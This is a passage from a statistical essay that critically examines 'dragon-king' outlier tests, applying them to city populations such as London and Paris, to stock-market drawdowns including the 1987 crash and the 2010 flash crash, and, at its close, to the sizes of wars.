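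When the Weibull's tail was somewhat fatter than exponential, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the statistic. With a shape parameter of about 0.6, about 3.5% of values are more than five times the average, compared with 0.7% for an exponential. A sample of 30 would contain about one such value, which can easily pass for an outlier.

Checking the fit of the exponential first gives little protection. Wheatley and Sornette used a likelihood-ratio test to compare the exponential with the true Weibull distribution. This was the most favorable comparison possible, since an analyst would not normally know the right alternative, yet with 30 points the test failed to reject the exponential half the time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common general check of fit, rejected it even less often.

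When the true tail was thinner than the assumed exponential, the robust and standard sum statistics made the opposite error, finding three genuine outliers less often. The likelihood-ratio test usually missed this mismatch too, keeping the exponential model in 60% to 80% of samples for a range of thinner tails.

Janczura and Weron ran a similar experiment with their bands, using 10,000 simulated samples for each distribution. They recorded how often the fourth-largest event fell outside the 95% band, which should happen in 5% of samples if the model is right and the fit is good. The table gives their results for samples of 1,000.

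| True distribution | Fitted model | Fit to top 10%, omitting top 1% | Fit to top 25%, omitting top 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Power law | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| Power law | Stretched exponential | 52.4% | 96.6% |
| Stretched exponential | Stretched exponential | 5.8% | 8.0% |
| Stretched exponential | Power law | 6.1% | 78.1% |

The second row is the most troubling for the dragon-king hypothesis. An analyst who fits a stretched exponential to power-law data will find an "outlier" in more than half of the samples, although every event came from the same distribution. In the last row, the large events are smaller than the fitted curve predicts, because a stretched exponential eventually falls below any power law.

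Janczura and Weron found that the largest falls in the Nasdaq index were outliers or not depending on whether they fitted a stretched exponential distribution to all the falls or only to the large ones. They concluded that dragon-kings are "a model dependent feature".

Extreme value theory shows that, for a broad class of distributions, the tail above a high enough threshold is close to either an exponential or a power law. A researcher who raises the threshold can therefore, in principle, use the tests without knowing the full distribution. But this result holds only in the limit, and how high the threshold must be depends on the unknown distribution. Raising the threshold also leaves fewer events to test.

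Tests for dragon-kings can give false positives even when the fitted model is correct. In *On the identification of Dragon Kings among extreme-valued outliers*, Riva, Neuman and Guadagnini (2013) generated 12 artificial signals of about 50,000 points each from a single process whose tails follow a power law, so none contained a dragon-king. In every signal some points fell outside at least one of the confidence bands, and in five the largest value did. They applied the DK-test to those five, and it classified the largest value as a dragon-king in three. They also obtained false dragon-kings from independent draws, which the tests formally require, and concluded that the tests are not robust enough for reliable diagnosis.

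That conclusion is somewhat harsh on the DK-test. Each signal has a positive and a negative tail, so there were 24 tails, and a test at the 0.10 level should give two or three false alarms. The three confirmed cases roughly match that number. The finding does show that a single result at that level is weak evidence once a researcher has searched through many data sets.

### Choices made after seeing the data

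A p-value of 0.10 means one false alarm in ten only if the analyst fixes the procedure before seeing the data. The U-test as Pisarenko and Sornette describe it does not meet this condition, because they set the lower threshold "by visual inspection" and choose the number of suspected outliers the same way.

Choosing the number of suspected outliers after looking at the data makes the test's p-value too low. In a pure power law, the rank-weighted gaps are independent, and each has a 10% chance of being large enough to look significant at the 0.10 level. In a large sample, the chance that at least one of the top five gaps is that large is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An analyst who finds the most striking break in the plot and then tests the events above it therefore has roughly a 41% chance of a false positive, rather than the nominal 10%.

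The choice of threshold can hide an outlier or make one appear. Many real distributions curve gently downward on a log-log plot. If the threshold is too low, the fitted line is too shallow and the tail looks heavier than it is, so a true outlier falls below the line. If the fit uses only a short, steep stretch just below the suspected outliers, the fitted α is large and they stand out. Among German cities, Pisarenko and Sornette found no dragon-kings using the 55 largest and four using the 15 largest. They suggest defining a dragon-king "relative to some *m* preceding observations", which describes the problem accurately but leaves open which *m* to use.

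The study of schooling fish, which looked for unusually large collective turns, combines several of these choices. It finds the point that exceeds the fitted power law most, picks out, again by eye, the narrowest confidence band that still contains that point, and takes the p-value from that band. This p-value is too small, because a point chosen for being the most extreme will tend to lie near the edge of a wide band even if it follows the power law.

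Wheatley and Sornette offer a partial remedy. They repeat the test on a shrinking sample, from the top hundred events down to the top ten, and look for consistent rejection of the null model in the uppermost part. Picking the smallest p-value from these tests would often produce a false alarm. Long runs of rejections occur by chance much less often, so as a rough rule from their simulations, they require n/10 rejections in a row for a sample of n events, where n is between 10 and 100. A sample of 50 events would need five in a row.

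Automatic rules can replace some of the judgment. Bhattacharya, Kallitsis and Stoev (2018), in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers*, use the data to choose how many top values to set aside when estimating α, and treat those values as the outliers. *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as potential Dragon-Kings* applies the inward test with the robust statistic to two large Chinese earthquakes of the 1970s. An algorithm chooses the smallest magnitude to include, and the paper reports p-values for a range of boundaries around the cluster of earthquakes. For Haicheng, using only the earthquakes before the main shock, the p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.01. The result therefore does not depend on one boundary, although according to the paper the small number of earlier earthquakes may bias the null model.

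No rule corrects for how researchers choose which cases to test. They test London, Paris or the crash of 1987 because they already know that these cases are extreme. Avoiding this selection would require them to fix the threshold, the number of suspected outliers and the null model in advance and apply them to events that have not yet happened. For the largest events, that can mean waiting decades.

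## City sizes: London and Paris

Paris was the first city that anyone called a king. Cities also suit the tests well, because every country supplies a separate sample.

### Zipf's law

In many countries, the number of cities with more than S inhabitants is roughly proportional to 1/S. This is Zipf's law, a power law with α = 1. Gabaix's *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999) ranked the 135 largest American metropolitan areas of 1991 and found a slope of −1.005 on the log-log plot. The usual explanation is proportional growth, together with something that keeps small cities from shrinking to nothing.

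Under an exact Zipf's law, the second-largest city is on average half the size of the largest, but the ratio between them is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Gabaix puts the standard deviation of that ratio at 0.29.

Sornette claims that Paris is several times larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities, and that London is a similar outlier in Britain. His evidence for Paris is a 1998 plot of city size raised to the power 0.18 against the logarithm of rank. Because the power is so small, cities that fall on a straight line in this plot nearly follow Zipf's law.

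### Thirteen countries

Pisarenko and Sornette ran the U-test and the DK-test on the cities of 13 countries, using population figures from the website City Population. For Britain, they used the 194 cities with more than 50,300 people and estimated the power-law exponent α at 1.50 with London left out. Under that power law, the largest of 194 cities would typically have about 2.1 million people, but London had 7.6 million.

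The U-test gives p = 0.098 for London, just under the cutoff of 0.10. The estimate of α has a standard error of about 0.11, and changing α by that much gives p = 0.06 in one direction and 0.16 in the other. The DK-test also gives p below 0.10 if the comparison includes at least five of the gaps below London.

For Russia, the DK-test identifies Moscow and St. Petersburg together as outliers, but the U-test gives no p-value below 0.21. The plot of Russian cities curves downward as far as those two, so a straight line is a poor model for the other cities. Pisarenko and Sornette concede that a lognormal might describe the tail better, but the DK-test would not apply to it.

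For the 283 largest cities in the United States, the lowest p-value among the top ten is 0.40, and New York does not look like an outlier. The main fits for the other countries also show no outliers, although Paris comes close at p = 0.12.

Thirteen tests at the 0.10 level should give one or two false positives even if no country has an outlier. The U-test gave one positive result and the DK-test two, so the survey as a whole is weak evidence that outliers exist. This objection is weaker for Paris, because Laherrère had singled it out 15 years earlier.

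### City or agglomeration

A "city" in these data is usually an administrative unit, and each country draws its own boundaries. An agglomeration is the continuous built-up area, including the suburbs. Pisarenko and Sornette tested both cities and agglomerations for six countries.

| Country | Cities: α | Cities: lowest U-test p | Cities: DK-test | Agglomerations: α | Agglomerations: lowest U-test p | Agglomerations: DK-test |
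|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1.50 | 0.098 | London | 0.98 | 0.52 | none |
| France | 1.84 | 0.12 | none | 1.33 | 0.145 | Paris |
| Germany | 1.32 | 0.43 | none | 1.00 | 0.34 | none |
| United States | 1.41 | 0.40 | none | 1.29 | 0.27 | none |
| Canada | 0.78 | 0.26 | none | 0.74 | 0.41 | top three, in one setting |
| Brazil | 1.30 | 0.36 | none | 1.34 | 0.20 | top two, in a few settings |

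London's population grows only from 7.6 to 8.3 million between the two definitions. Other British cities grow much more, because places like Manchester are joined to towns that the city list counts separately. Merging those towns makes the tail heavier, and with an α of 0.98 a city of London's size is unremarkable.

The pattern is reversed for Paris, which has 2.2 million people in the administrative city and 10.1 million in the agglomeration. The DK-test finds no outlier among the cities but gives p = 0.007 for the agglomeration, which means the gap below Paris is at least five times the rank-weighted average of the gaps it is compared with. The U-test gives similar results under both definitions, with neither p-value for Paris below 0.10, so the study's only evidence that Paris is an outlier comes from the DK-test on agglomerations.

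The choice of boundary can also leave out most of a city. The study puts the largest Argentine city at 3.1 million people and finds no outlier there. Ades and Glaeser (1994), in *Trade and Circuses*, put Buenos Aires at 12 million, over 35% of the national population.

Gabaix suggests using agglomerations because an earlier comparison across countries found that Zipf's law holds better the more carefully researchers construct the agglomerations. It also makes sense that people who move for work choose an urban area rather than an administrative district. When cities are defined as agglomerations, Britain has no outlier and France may have one.

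### Which cities to compare with

The result also depends on how far down the ranking the fit goes. When Pisarenko and Sornette fitted the 55 largest German cities, α was 1.32, which makes a city twice as large 2.5 times rarer. When they fitted only ranks 5 to 15, α was 4.5, which makes such a city 23 times rarer, and each of the four largest cities had a p-value of 0.003 or less.

They ran a similar analysis on American agglomerations and found no outliers among the 39 largest. The top 14 seemed to depart from the rest of the plot, so they refitted the line to ranks 4 to 14 and got an α of 2.8. The DK-test then identified New York, Los Angeles and Chicago together as outliers, but only when the comparison used six to eight of the gaps below them. The U-test gave 0.16, 0.099 and 0.12 for the three cities.

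If a city is a dragon-king only relative to a stated number of smaller cities, as Pisarenko and Sornette suggest, these results do not conflict. But that definition weakens the link to the second part of the dragon-king claim, that dragon-kings come from a different process than smaller events, because the process that made Berlin large does not depend on how many other cities a researcher includes in the regression.

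Wheatley and Sornette returned to the question in 2015, using the 35 largest cities in each of 14 large countries. They tested whether the largest city in each country (the largest two in Russia) was an outlier, and repeated the test on ever smaller samples. London was the most significant case at every sample size, so they called it "absolutely clear" that London is an outlier. The p-value for the city of Paris stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, while for the agglomeration it ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 in samples of up to 25. They also found weaker evidence for Moscow and St. Petersburg together, Jakarta, and Mexico City.

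Jakarta tested as an outlier at the 0.10 level only in samples of about ten cities or fewer, and Mexico City only in samples below about 20. Wheatley and Sornette attribute this to the downward bend in the curve, which hides an outlier when the sample is too large. But a bend can also make cities look like outliers when the sample is too small, as may have happened with the German cities, and a plot of sizes cannot show which has occurred.

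Wheatley and Sornette used administrative cities because those figures cover more countries, and France was the only country they also tested by agglomeration. Their firmest conclusion, that London is a dragon-king, is therefore based on the definition that favors that conclusion. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute and colleagues, 2013) also calls London a dragon-king, but it relies on a plot like the one for Paris and on the two tests by Pisarenko and Sornette.

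### Why capitals grow so large

Economists also question the null model. In *Zipf's Law for Cities: A Cross Country Investigation*, Soo rejected Zipf's law for 53 of 73 countries with one method of estimating α and for 30 with another. Researchers have argued over whether the power law or its main alternative, the lognormal, fits better. Wheatley and Sornette consider the matter settled in favor of the power law for the 1,000 largest cities.

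A lognormal would not account for the largest cities. Its curve bends downward on a log-log plot, so a lognormal that follows the bend in the Russian data would predict a smaller population for the largest city than the straight line does, and Moscow would be more of an outlier.

The rival explanation from urban economics is political. Geographers call a city that dwarfs the others in its country a primate city, a term that goes back to Mark Jefferson in 1939. Galiani and Kim recount in *Political Centralization and Urban Primacy* that Jefferson noticed "capital" and "primate city" meant the same thing almost everywhere except the United States, where many capitals were unimportant towns. Gabaix sees no outliers among daily stock returns, but he accepts them among capital cities. He writes that in most countries the capital is larger than Zipf's law would warrant, and calls it "a peculiar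 object, driven by unique political forces".

The results for the 13 countries partly fit this. London, Paris and Moscow are capitals, and St. Petersburg was one for about two centuries. The United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil have their governments in smaller cities, and their largest cities do not stand out as outliers in the city data. But Tokyo, a capital, does not stand out either.

Ades and Glaeser compared the largest cities of 85 countries, using averages for 1970 to 1985. Holding income, land area and population outside the main city constant, they found that the main city was 42% larger if it was also the capital. It was about 45% larger under a dictatorship, which they rounded to 50% in the 1995 published version. Countries with high tariffs or poor transport also tended to have larger main cities.

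Their explanation is a model in which a government taxes the capital and the rest of the country separately. Only a revolt in the capital can overthrow it, so an unstable government taxes the capital lightly. A dictator can also ignore voters elsewhere and tax them more. People then move to where taxes are lower or benefits higher, and the capital grows. One of their examples is ancient Rome, where 320,000 people were receiving free grain by 46 BC.

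Ades and Glaeser tested whether large capitals instead make dictatorships more likely, since seizing one city would then be enough to seize the country. Main cities in dictatorships grew 1.3 percentage points a year faster between 1970 and 1985, and a large main city in 1970 did not make a country more likely to be a dictatorship in 1985.

The capital effect is less certain than the dictatorship effect, because 77 of the 85 main cities were capitals and the estimate depends on the other eight. Together, the two effects would roughly double a city's size. London is about 3.6 times as large as the law fitted to British cities typically predicts, and the Paris agglomeration is about three times as large as expected, so average political effects of this size do not explain all of the excess.

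A comparison between countries also cannot rule out that governments settled in places that would have grown anyway. Kay (2021), in *What Do We Think of When We Think of Capital Cities?*, raises this possibility for London, which is a port. Bluhm, Lessmann and Schaudt (2022), in *The Political Geography of Cities*, came closer to an experiment by following cities through hundreds of reforms between 1987 and 2018 that created or moved regional capitals. Cities that became regional capitals grew faster over the following years, and so did places nearby. The journal version of the paper identifies two reasons, the arrival of educated migrants and higher public and private investment. The reforms show that political status itself makes cities grow, though the size of the effect may be different for national capitals.

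### A city is not an event

Unlike a crash or an earthquake, a city's population accumulates over centuries of births, deaths and moves, so no event that made London can be separated from its ordinary growth. For a city, a different process would have to be a lasting growth advantage that other cities lack. Such an advantage would violate the assumption behind Zipf's law that average growth is the same for cities of all sizes.

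London had such an advantage for a long time. Ades and Glaeser cite estimates that it grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, while its share of England's population rose from 2.25% to 9.5%. By these estimates, London grew about one percentage point a year faster than the country for 150 years. They credit trade, helped by better carts and ships, and politics, including the Stuart kings' practice of taxing the provinces and granting monopolies to London merchants. They say it is unclear which mattered more.

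Luck could also produce such a run. Gabaix estimates that the random part of British city growth between 1800 and 1850 had a variance of 5% per decade. If growth was equally random in earlier decades, a given city would match London's gain in share over 150 years about one time in fifty, and more often if other towns were also outgrowing the countryside. Among several dozen towns, one such run would not be surprising. But London was already the largest city in England in 1520, so it is not simply the town that turned out to be luckiest.

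The null model is doubtful for France in particular because French cities change slowly. In Gabaix's simulations, city sizes come very close to Zipf's law once the accumulated variance of growth reaches 0.7. That takes about 70 years at a variance of 10% per decade, but about 550 years at the 1.26% per decade of French cities in the twentieth century. The size of Paris may therefore reflect conditions that ended long ago. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) calls the historical roots of the Paris effect "difficult to unravel", and in 2009 Sornette attributed the effect to centuries of centralized French government.

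Yukalov and Sornette (2012), in *Statistical Outliers and Dragon-Kings as Bose-Condensed Droplets*, offer a formal mechanism, borrowed from the physics of very cold gases, in which a large share of the atoms can collect in the lowest energy level. In their model, a city's attraction to residents falls exponentially with its rank, at a rate β. For large cities this gives approximately

size = 1/(β(rank − μ)),

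which is Zipf's law with a small shift μ. The size of the smallest city on the list fixes μ, and a larger β means a larger μ. When μ reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite size for the city of rank 1. Yukalov and Sornette then remove that city from the distribution and treat it as a dragon-king, with the formula still describing the rest.

At μ = 0.9, before the threshold is reached, the formula already makes the largest city 11 times the size of the second, so a large gap does not show that the threshold has been crossed. The model does not predict how large the removed city will be, and Yukalov and Sornette did not fit it to any country. It assumes that city sizes have settled into a steady state, which is doubtful for France. It also makes a city's attraction depend only on its rank, so being the seat of government has no effect.

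Political advantage can also affect city sizes where no outlier appears. Wilkinson, Haslam McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Political Centralization, Federalism, and Urbanization*, describe the dominance of capital cities as an enduring feature of Australian states, and an extreme one in some of them. In the national list, these capitals form a group of large cities, and the U-test detects no outlier (p = 0.18).

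## Stock-market crashes

Price records contain thousands of market falls, each with a first and last day, so they provide far more data for outlier tests than a list of cities does. The results still depend on what a researcher counts as one fall.

### Why Sornette measures drawdowns

Studies of market risk usually measure price changes over a fixed period, such as a day. Sornette argues that this splits a crash into pieces that each look ordinary, whereas a drawdown includes the whole run of losses. On the Nasdaq, a one-day fall of 10% happens about once in four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in four million years. Yet many crashes of 30% or more have happened around the world in recent decades. Sornette concludes that large losses sometimes depend on one another.

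The usual check for dependence between returns on different days is their correlation, which can miss it. *Large Stock Market Price Drawdowns Are Outliers* gives a toy example in which a coin is tossed each day and scored +1 or −1. Each day's price change is that day's score plus the product of the previous two days' scores. Price changes on different days are uncorrelated, yet the price never falls more than two days in a row.

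The same paper analyzes the Dow's largest drawdown, a 30.7% fall over four trading days in October 1987. The daily losses were 3.8%, 2.4%, 4.6% and, on Black Monday, 19 October, 22.6%. If daily losses were independent and exponentially distributed with an average of about 0.63%, this sequence would have a probability of about 10^−23.

Most of that rarity comes from assuming an exponential curve, not from assuming that the days are independent. Under the exponential curve, the 22.6% loss alone has a probability of about 3 × 10^−16. But the Dow's daily returns follow a power law with α of about 3. The index loses 5% in a day about once every two years, so under the power law it should lose 22.6% about once in 185 years. The three falls before Black Monday remain unlikely as independent events under the same law, with a probability of roughly one in five million.

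The days are clearly not independent, but losses need not cause further losses. Markets have calm and turbulent periods, and large moves in both directions cluster in the turbulent ones. Of the 14 largest drawdowns of the Dow between 1900 and 2000, ten happened between 1929 and 1933. In such a period, three large falls in a row are far more likely than one in a billion, even without a special mechanism for crashes.

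### One curve or two

Johansen and Sornette extended their work on the Dow to 12 stock indices, three exchange rates, gold and 29 large American companies. They fitted a stretched exponential to the drawdowns of each, so that the number of drawdowns larger than x is

N(x) = A·exp(−(x/χ)^z).

Here A is the total number of drawdowns and χ sets their typical size. If z is below 1, the tail is fatter than an exponential. For the Dow, χ was 1.33% and z was 0.84.

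The curve described about 98% of the drawdowns. The largest were up to three times the size it predicted. Every stock index had outliers except the French CAC 40, and the Japanese Nikkei was a borderline case. In his 2009 summary of this work, Sornette wrote that about 99% of drawdowns follow one curve. He reported that tests reject, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that the remaining few belong to the same distribution.

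Johansen and Sornette also ran a second test that did not depend on any curve. They shuffled the daily returns of each series 1,000 times, which keeps every return but destroys their order, and counted how often the shuffled series had as many large drawdowns as the real one. For the indices, currencies and gold, the real series had more large drawdowns than the shuffled ones, at about 99% confidence. The results for individual companies were weaker, and only six of 25 reached 98%.

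This test shows that the order of the days matters, but not why, because shuffling breaks up volatile periods as well as any chain of losses that feed on each other. Johansen and Sornette also set the size that counted as "large" at the point where the real data departed from the fitted curve, which biases the test toward finding more large events in the real data than in the shuffled data.

An appendix to their paper contains a more basic objection to the exponential null model. It shows that independent daily returns produce exponential drawdowns only if the returns have exponential or thinner tails. If daily returns follow a power law, the drawdowns follow one with the same exponent α, because a very large drawdown is then usually one very large daily loss plus a few small ones. With α = 3, a drawdown as large as that of October 1987 should happen about once in 460 years, which gives it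 about a one in five chance of happening in a given century. Johansen and Sornette had estimated in 1998 that it should happen once in 16,000 years or more.

The second-largest drawdown in their list, a 28.8% loss over two trading days, probably overstates the real fall. It starts at an index level of 76.7 at the end of July 1914, just before the New York exchange closed for more than four months. Dow Jones later recalculated the index from the December reopening with a different set of stocks, which put it at a much lower level. Most of the 28.8% seems to come from joining the original series to the recalculated one.

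Janczura and Weron tested how the choice of fitted curve affects which Nasdaq drawdowns look like outliers. In the index's closing values from February 1971 to May 2000, they found 1,543 drawdowns, slightly more than the 1,495 that Johansen and Sornette had counted over what seems to be the same period. When they fitted a stretched exponential to all the drawdowns, they got nearly the same parameters as Johansen and Sornette, and almost all of the largest 10% fell outside the confidence band. When they fitted the same kind of curve only to the large drawdowns, leaving out the top 1%, even the most extreme ones lay inside the band. They concluded from this contrast that whether dragon-kings appear depends on the model.

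The first fit is stronger evidence against the dragon-king claim than the second. If about 150 drawdowns deviate from a curve, the curve is wrong, because it is implausible that 150 separate crashes had a special cause. The second fit is a fair test of the extremes, since the 15 or so largest drawdowns had no influence on the curve that predicted them. But it describes only the tail, so Johansen and Sornette could answer that small and large drawdowns still follow different curves, with the change at a fall of about 5% to 7%. A single fat-tailed distribution that bends gradually would look much the same, and 1,543 drawdowns may be too few to tell the difference.

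### Falls within a day

Data at shorter intervals provide many more falls. *Power law scaling and "Dragon-Kings" in distributions of intraday financial drawdowns* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2014) uses prices recorded every 30 seconds from 2005 to 2011 for 20 futures contracts, which are agreements to trade a stock index later at a price fixed now. Each contract had between 46,000 and 195,000 drawdowns, typically lasting one or two minutes.

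They changed the definition of a drawdown so that a tiny gain during a long fall does not split the fall in two. A drawdown ends only when the price has recovered by more than one standard deviation of the previous day's 30-second returns. They also measured the size of drawdowns in units of this standard deviation, so that falls in calm and turbulent years are comparable.

The null model came from shuffling the 30-second returns within each day. Unlike the earlier shuffling of daily returns, this kept the difference between calm and turbulent days. The shuffled drawdowns followed a stretched exponential with a shape parameter of about 0.9, while most of the real distributions had a power-law tail with α between 4 and 5. More than half of the drawdowns in those tails contained no extreme 30-second return, so most large falls were runs of moderate moves.

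The very largest falls were partly different. The shuffled data for four contracts, on the CAC 40, the British FTSE, the S&P 500 and the Dow, also contained a few extreme drawdowns, because a single 30-second move was so large that it produced an extreme drawdown wherever the shuffling put it.

Filimonov and Sornette modified the DK-test to look for outliers. In their version, the top r events count as outliers only if each one fails the test when put back alone among the remaining events, and the next event down passes. Among the 200 largest drawdowns of each contract, this test found 11 outliers in 7 of the 20 contracts, all from three episodes.

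| Episode | Contracts with outliers | Number of outlier falls | Largest, in units of the previous day's volatility | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 7 July 2005 | CAC 40, DAX, FTSE, IBEX | 6 | 176 | 3 to 12 minutes |
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | S&P 500, Dow, Nasdaq | 3 | 165 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| European "mini flash crash", 27 December 2010 | CAC 40, DAX | 2 | 215 | 4 to 8 minutes |

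In the flash crash, the main S&P 500 futures contract lost 5.7% in four minutes and regained 4% in the next three. Filimonov and Sornette point out that a researcher using 15-minute returns would have seen nothing unusual. This is the strongest practical argument for measuring drawdowns, since any fixed window that includes the rebound hides the fall.

The mini flash crash is the largest fall in the table partly because it is measured against the volatility of the last session before Christmas, which was probably quiet. The result also depends on the quantity tested. When Filimonov and Sornette tested the speed of falls instead of their size, a power law fitted almost perfectly, and none of the 11 stood out.

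Filimonov and Sornette also pooled the drawdowns of all 20 contracts, and the tests gave conflicting results. The original DK-test identified up to 400 outliers, an extreme case of swamping, while the modified test identified none. They attribute this to the modified test's lack of power, since it needs a clean break between outliers and ordinary events, and the pooled tail left the power law gradually. They then used the U-test, which identified 23 outliers, including all 11 found in the separate contracts.

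The U-test assumes that these 23 falls are independent, but ten of them happened on the morning of the London bombings, when linked markets fell together. Even if each episode is counted only once, the three in the table stand out. The fitted power law (α = 4.64, with 5,197 falls above the threshold) predicts an average of 0.16 falls of size 165 or more, and three separate episodes reached that size. This makes intraday falls stronger evidence of outliers than the century of daily data from the Dow.

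Wheatley and Sornette later reported that the modified DK-test used the wrong null distribution for its individual steps. They repeated the analysis with their inward test and robust statistic on the 11 American and European contracts other than the Italian one, and eight of the 11 had at least one outlier. The additional contract was the Swiss SMI. In most cases the largest outliers again came from the three episodes.

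The number of outliers in each contract was partly a matter of judgment. Wheatley and Sornette tested samples ranging from the 10 largest drawdowns to the 1,000 largest. For the CAC 40 and the FTSE, the number of outliers hardly changed with sample size. For the S&P 500, they could have chosen any number from zero to seven, and they called the choice subjective. For the Spanish IBEX, the test found seven outliers at some sample sizes, but they chose one because that result was more stable.

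### Was October 1987 an outlier?

Even Sornette and others who argue for dragon-kings usually find no outliers among single-day market moves. *Critical Market Crashes* makes one exception, the crash of October 1987. The economists Schluter and Trede disputed that exception in a 2008 study of the Dow's daily returns from January 1977 to January 2005. Wheatley and Sornette reanalyzed those returns in 2015.

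Schluter and Trede first removed the effect of turbulent spells with a GARCH model, which predicts each day's volatility from recent moves, and kept the part of each return that the model did not explain. This makes Black Monday less extreme, because the falls of the previous three days had already raised the expected volatility. They then compared each of the two largest adjusted losses with the next largest, using an α estimated from 732 observations. Neither was an outlier at the 0.05 level.

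Wheatley and Sornette made three objections. The distribution changes shape below the 200 largest losses, so a fit to 732 losses hides outliers. The second-largest adjusted loss is close in size to the largest, which makes the largest harder to detect as an outlier. The top six or seven losses also seem to follow a heavier tail than the rest, so researchers should test them together.

Separate power laws fitted to the seven largest losses and the next 193 had exponents α of 1.8 and 3.8, respectively. If all 200 losses followed the second law, a difference this large would have a probability of 0.02. A likelihood-ratio test gave p = 0.07 in favor of two laws over one. A block test of the six largest losses against the top 200 gave p = 0.04, and the DK-test gave p-values below 0.04 for every sample size from 20 to 200.

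These p-values are too small, because Wheatley and Sornette chose the number six after looking at the plot. Their objections about the sample of 732 and about masking are sound. The reanalysis therefore does more to undermine the earlier finding that the 1987 crash was ordinary than to show that it was not.

It also changes the outlier from Black Monday alone to a group of six events, including Black Monday, that have little in common.

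| Adjusted rank | Date | Explanation that Wheatley and Sornette give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 October 1987 | End of a large bubble |
| 2 | 13 October 1989 | Usually linked to a fall in the junk-bond market |
| 3 | 17 September 2001 | First trading day after the attacks of 11 September |
| 4 | 15 November 1991 | Unclear |
| 5 | 27 October 1997 | Asian crisis, and partly the end of a bubble |
| 6 | 9 November 1986 | No clear outside cause |

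The last date was a Sunday. The Dow fell sharply on 11 September 1986, so the day and month were probably swapped. By these explanations, one of the six came from an outside shock and two from bubbles, while the other three have no agreed cause or a doubtful one. The cases differ so much that their shared departure from the power law is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

There is some direct evidence of a feedback process in the 1987 crash. Some large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall to limit losses, so each fall led to more selling. According to Johansen and Sornette, unfilled sell orders also carried over from one day to the next and made the crash worse. This evidence does not depend on whether the size of the fall was an outlier.

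### Data that include March 2020

Liu, Dashti Moghaddam and Serota (2023), in *Are there Dragon Kings in the Stock Market?*, studied the S&P 500 from 1970 to 2021, a period that includes Black Monday, the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid crash of March 2020. They measured realized volatility, the square root of the average squared daily return over n days, scaled to a year. A market that moves 1% every day has a realized volatility of about 16, and the tail of their distribution began at 40.

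For single days, a power law fitted the tail well, with no outliers in either direction. For averages over longer periods, up to 21 days, the tail rose above the fitted line and then dropped far below it at the largest values. Liu and colleagues call these largest values "negative dragon-kings" because they are smaller than the power law predicts. The apparent dragon-kings just before the drop nearly vanished when Liu and colleagues used a fixed rule, instead of judging by eye, to choose which points to leave out of the fit.

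The method may cause part of the drop. If the 21-day windows overlap, a single extreme day falls in 21 of them and produces a cluster of nearly equal values just below the maximum. Realized volatility also does not distinguish gains from losses, so it cannot show whether losses continued for longer than expected by chance.

*Asymmetry in Distributions of Accumulated Gains and Losses in Stock Returns* (2025) analyzed gains and losses separately, using S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2024. Losses had much heavier tails than gains. But for returns accumulated over more days, the power law fitted worse, and the largest losses and gains were smaller than it predicted. The paper suggests that the index can't move without limit because it covers 500 companies. *Broken Symmetry of Stock Returns* (2025) also found a heavier tail for losses, in data from 1980 to 2025, and *Broken Symmetry, Conservation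 Law, and Scaling in Accumulated Stock Returns* (2026) again found that the extreme ends of the tails thin out over longer periods.

These results contradict Johansen and Sornette less than they seem to. A fall can be too large for an exponential curve and too small for a power law. None of the four studies measures drawdowns, and a return over a fixed number of days includes any rebound within the window. A closer replication would apply the drawdown tests to data that include March 2020 and the fall of April 2025, after the American tariff announcement. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), Sornette still writes that large drawdowns "form a distinct statistical class" when researchers measure them as runs of losses.

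### Self-excitation and outside shocks

If a different process produces some crashes, researchers should be able to detect it without looking at the size of the fall. Filimonov and Sornette tried to do this in earlier work with a self-excitation model, in which each trade or price change can trigger others. As in models of earthquake cascades, the branching ratio n is the share of events triggered by earlier events. Wheatley and Sornette report that up to 70% to 80% of trades are responses to previous trades, on time scales from fractions of a second to tens of minutes. At n = 0.8, one trade prompted by outside news leads to a cascade of five trades on average, including itself.

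Filimonov and Sornette argue that a market becomes unstable when n approaches or passes 1, because nearly all trading is then a response to other trading. They report that this happened slightly before and during the flash crash. They estimate n from the timing of events, so it measures coupling independently of how far the price fell. Consistent with this, the official American investigation, by their summary, found that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, did not start the fall but greatly amplified it.

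One limit of the measure is that the model has to distinguish trades that trigger each other from a burst of trades by people reacting separately to the same news. A warning "slightly before" a fall may also give no one time to act when the whole fall lasts four minutes. Filimonov and Sornette classify the European fall of December 2010 as self-generated too, because outside news did not set it off, but this is weaker evidence than a measured rise in n.

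The London bombings are the clearest counterexample to the idea that warning signs precede outliers. They produced six of the 11 outlier falls in the first analysis, and the largest outliers in five European contracts in the second. These outliers fit the size claim as well as the flash crash does, and the process behind them was different from everyday trading. But no pattern in prices could have signalled them in advance, because the cause was a terrorist attack. The outlying falls in the FTSE began at 9:52 and 10:14 that morning, after the attacks had started, so a trader could have had warning only from the news.

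The same applies to 17 September 2001, the third-largest loss in the reanalysis of the Dow. Any claim that crashes are predictable can therefore apply only to falls that build up inside the market. A test of sizes cannot identify such falls, because it classifies a fall caused by a bombing in the same way as a flash crash.

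## Wars and terrorist attacks

Researchers have at most a few hundred wars to study, compared with thousands of market falls, and two of those wars account for most of the deaths. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson began the statistical study of war in the 1940s. As Clauset (2019) recounts in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Richardson examined wars between states from 1820 to 1945. He concluded that their sizes follow a power law and that new wars begin at random, with the same probability every year. Political scientists call the power-law finding Richardson's law.

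*Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011) lists 118 wars between 1495 and 1997 that involved at least one major power. The two world wars account for 35 million of the 50 million battle deaths. A bell curve fitted to the list puts the Second World War ten standard deviations above the average, which would make it practically impossible.

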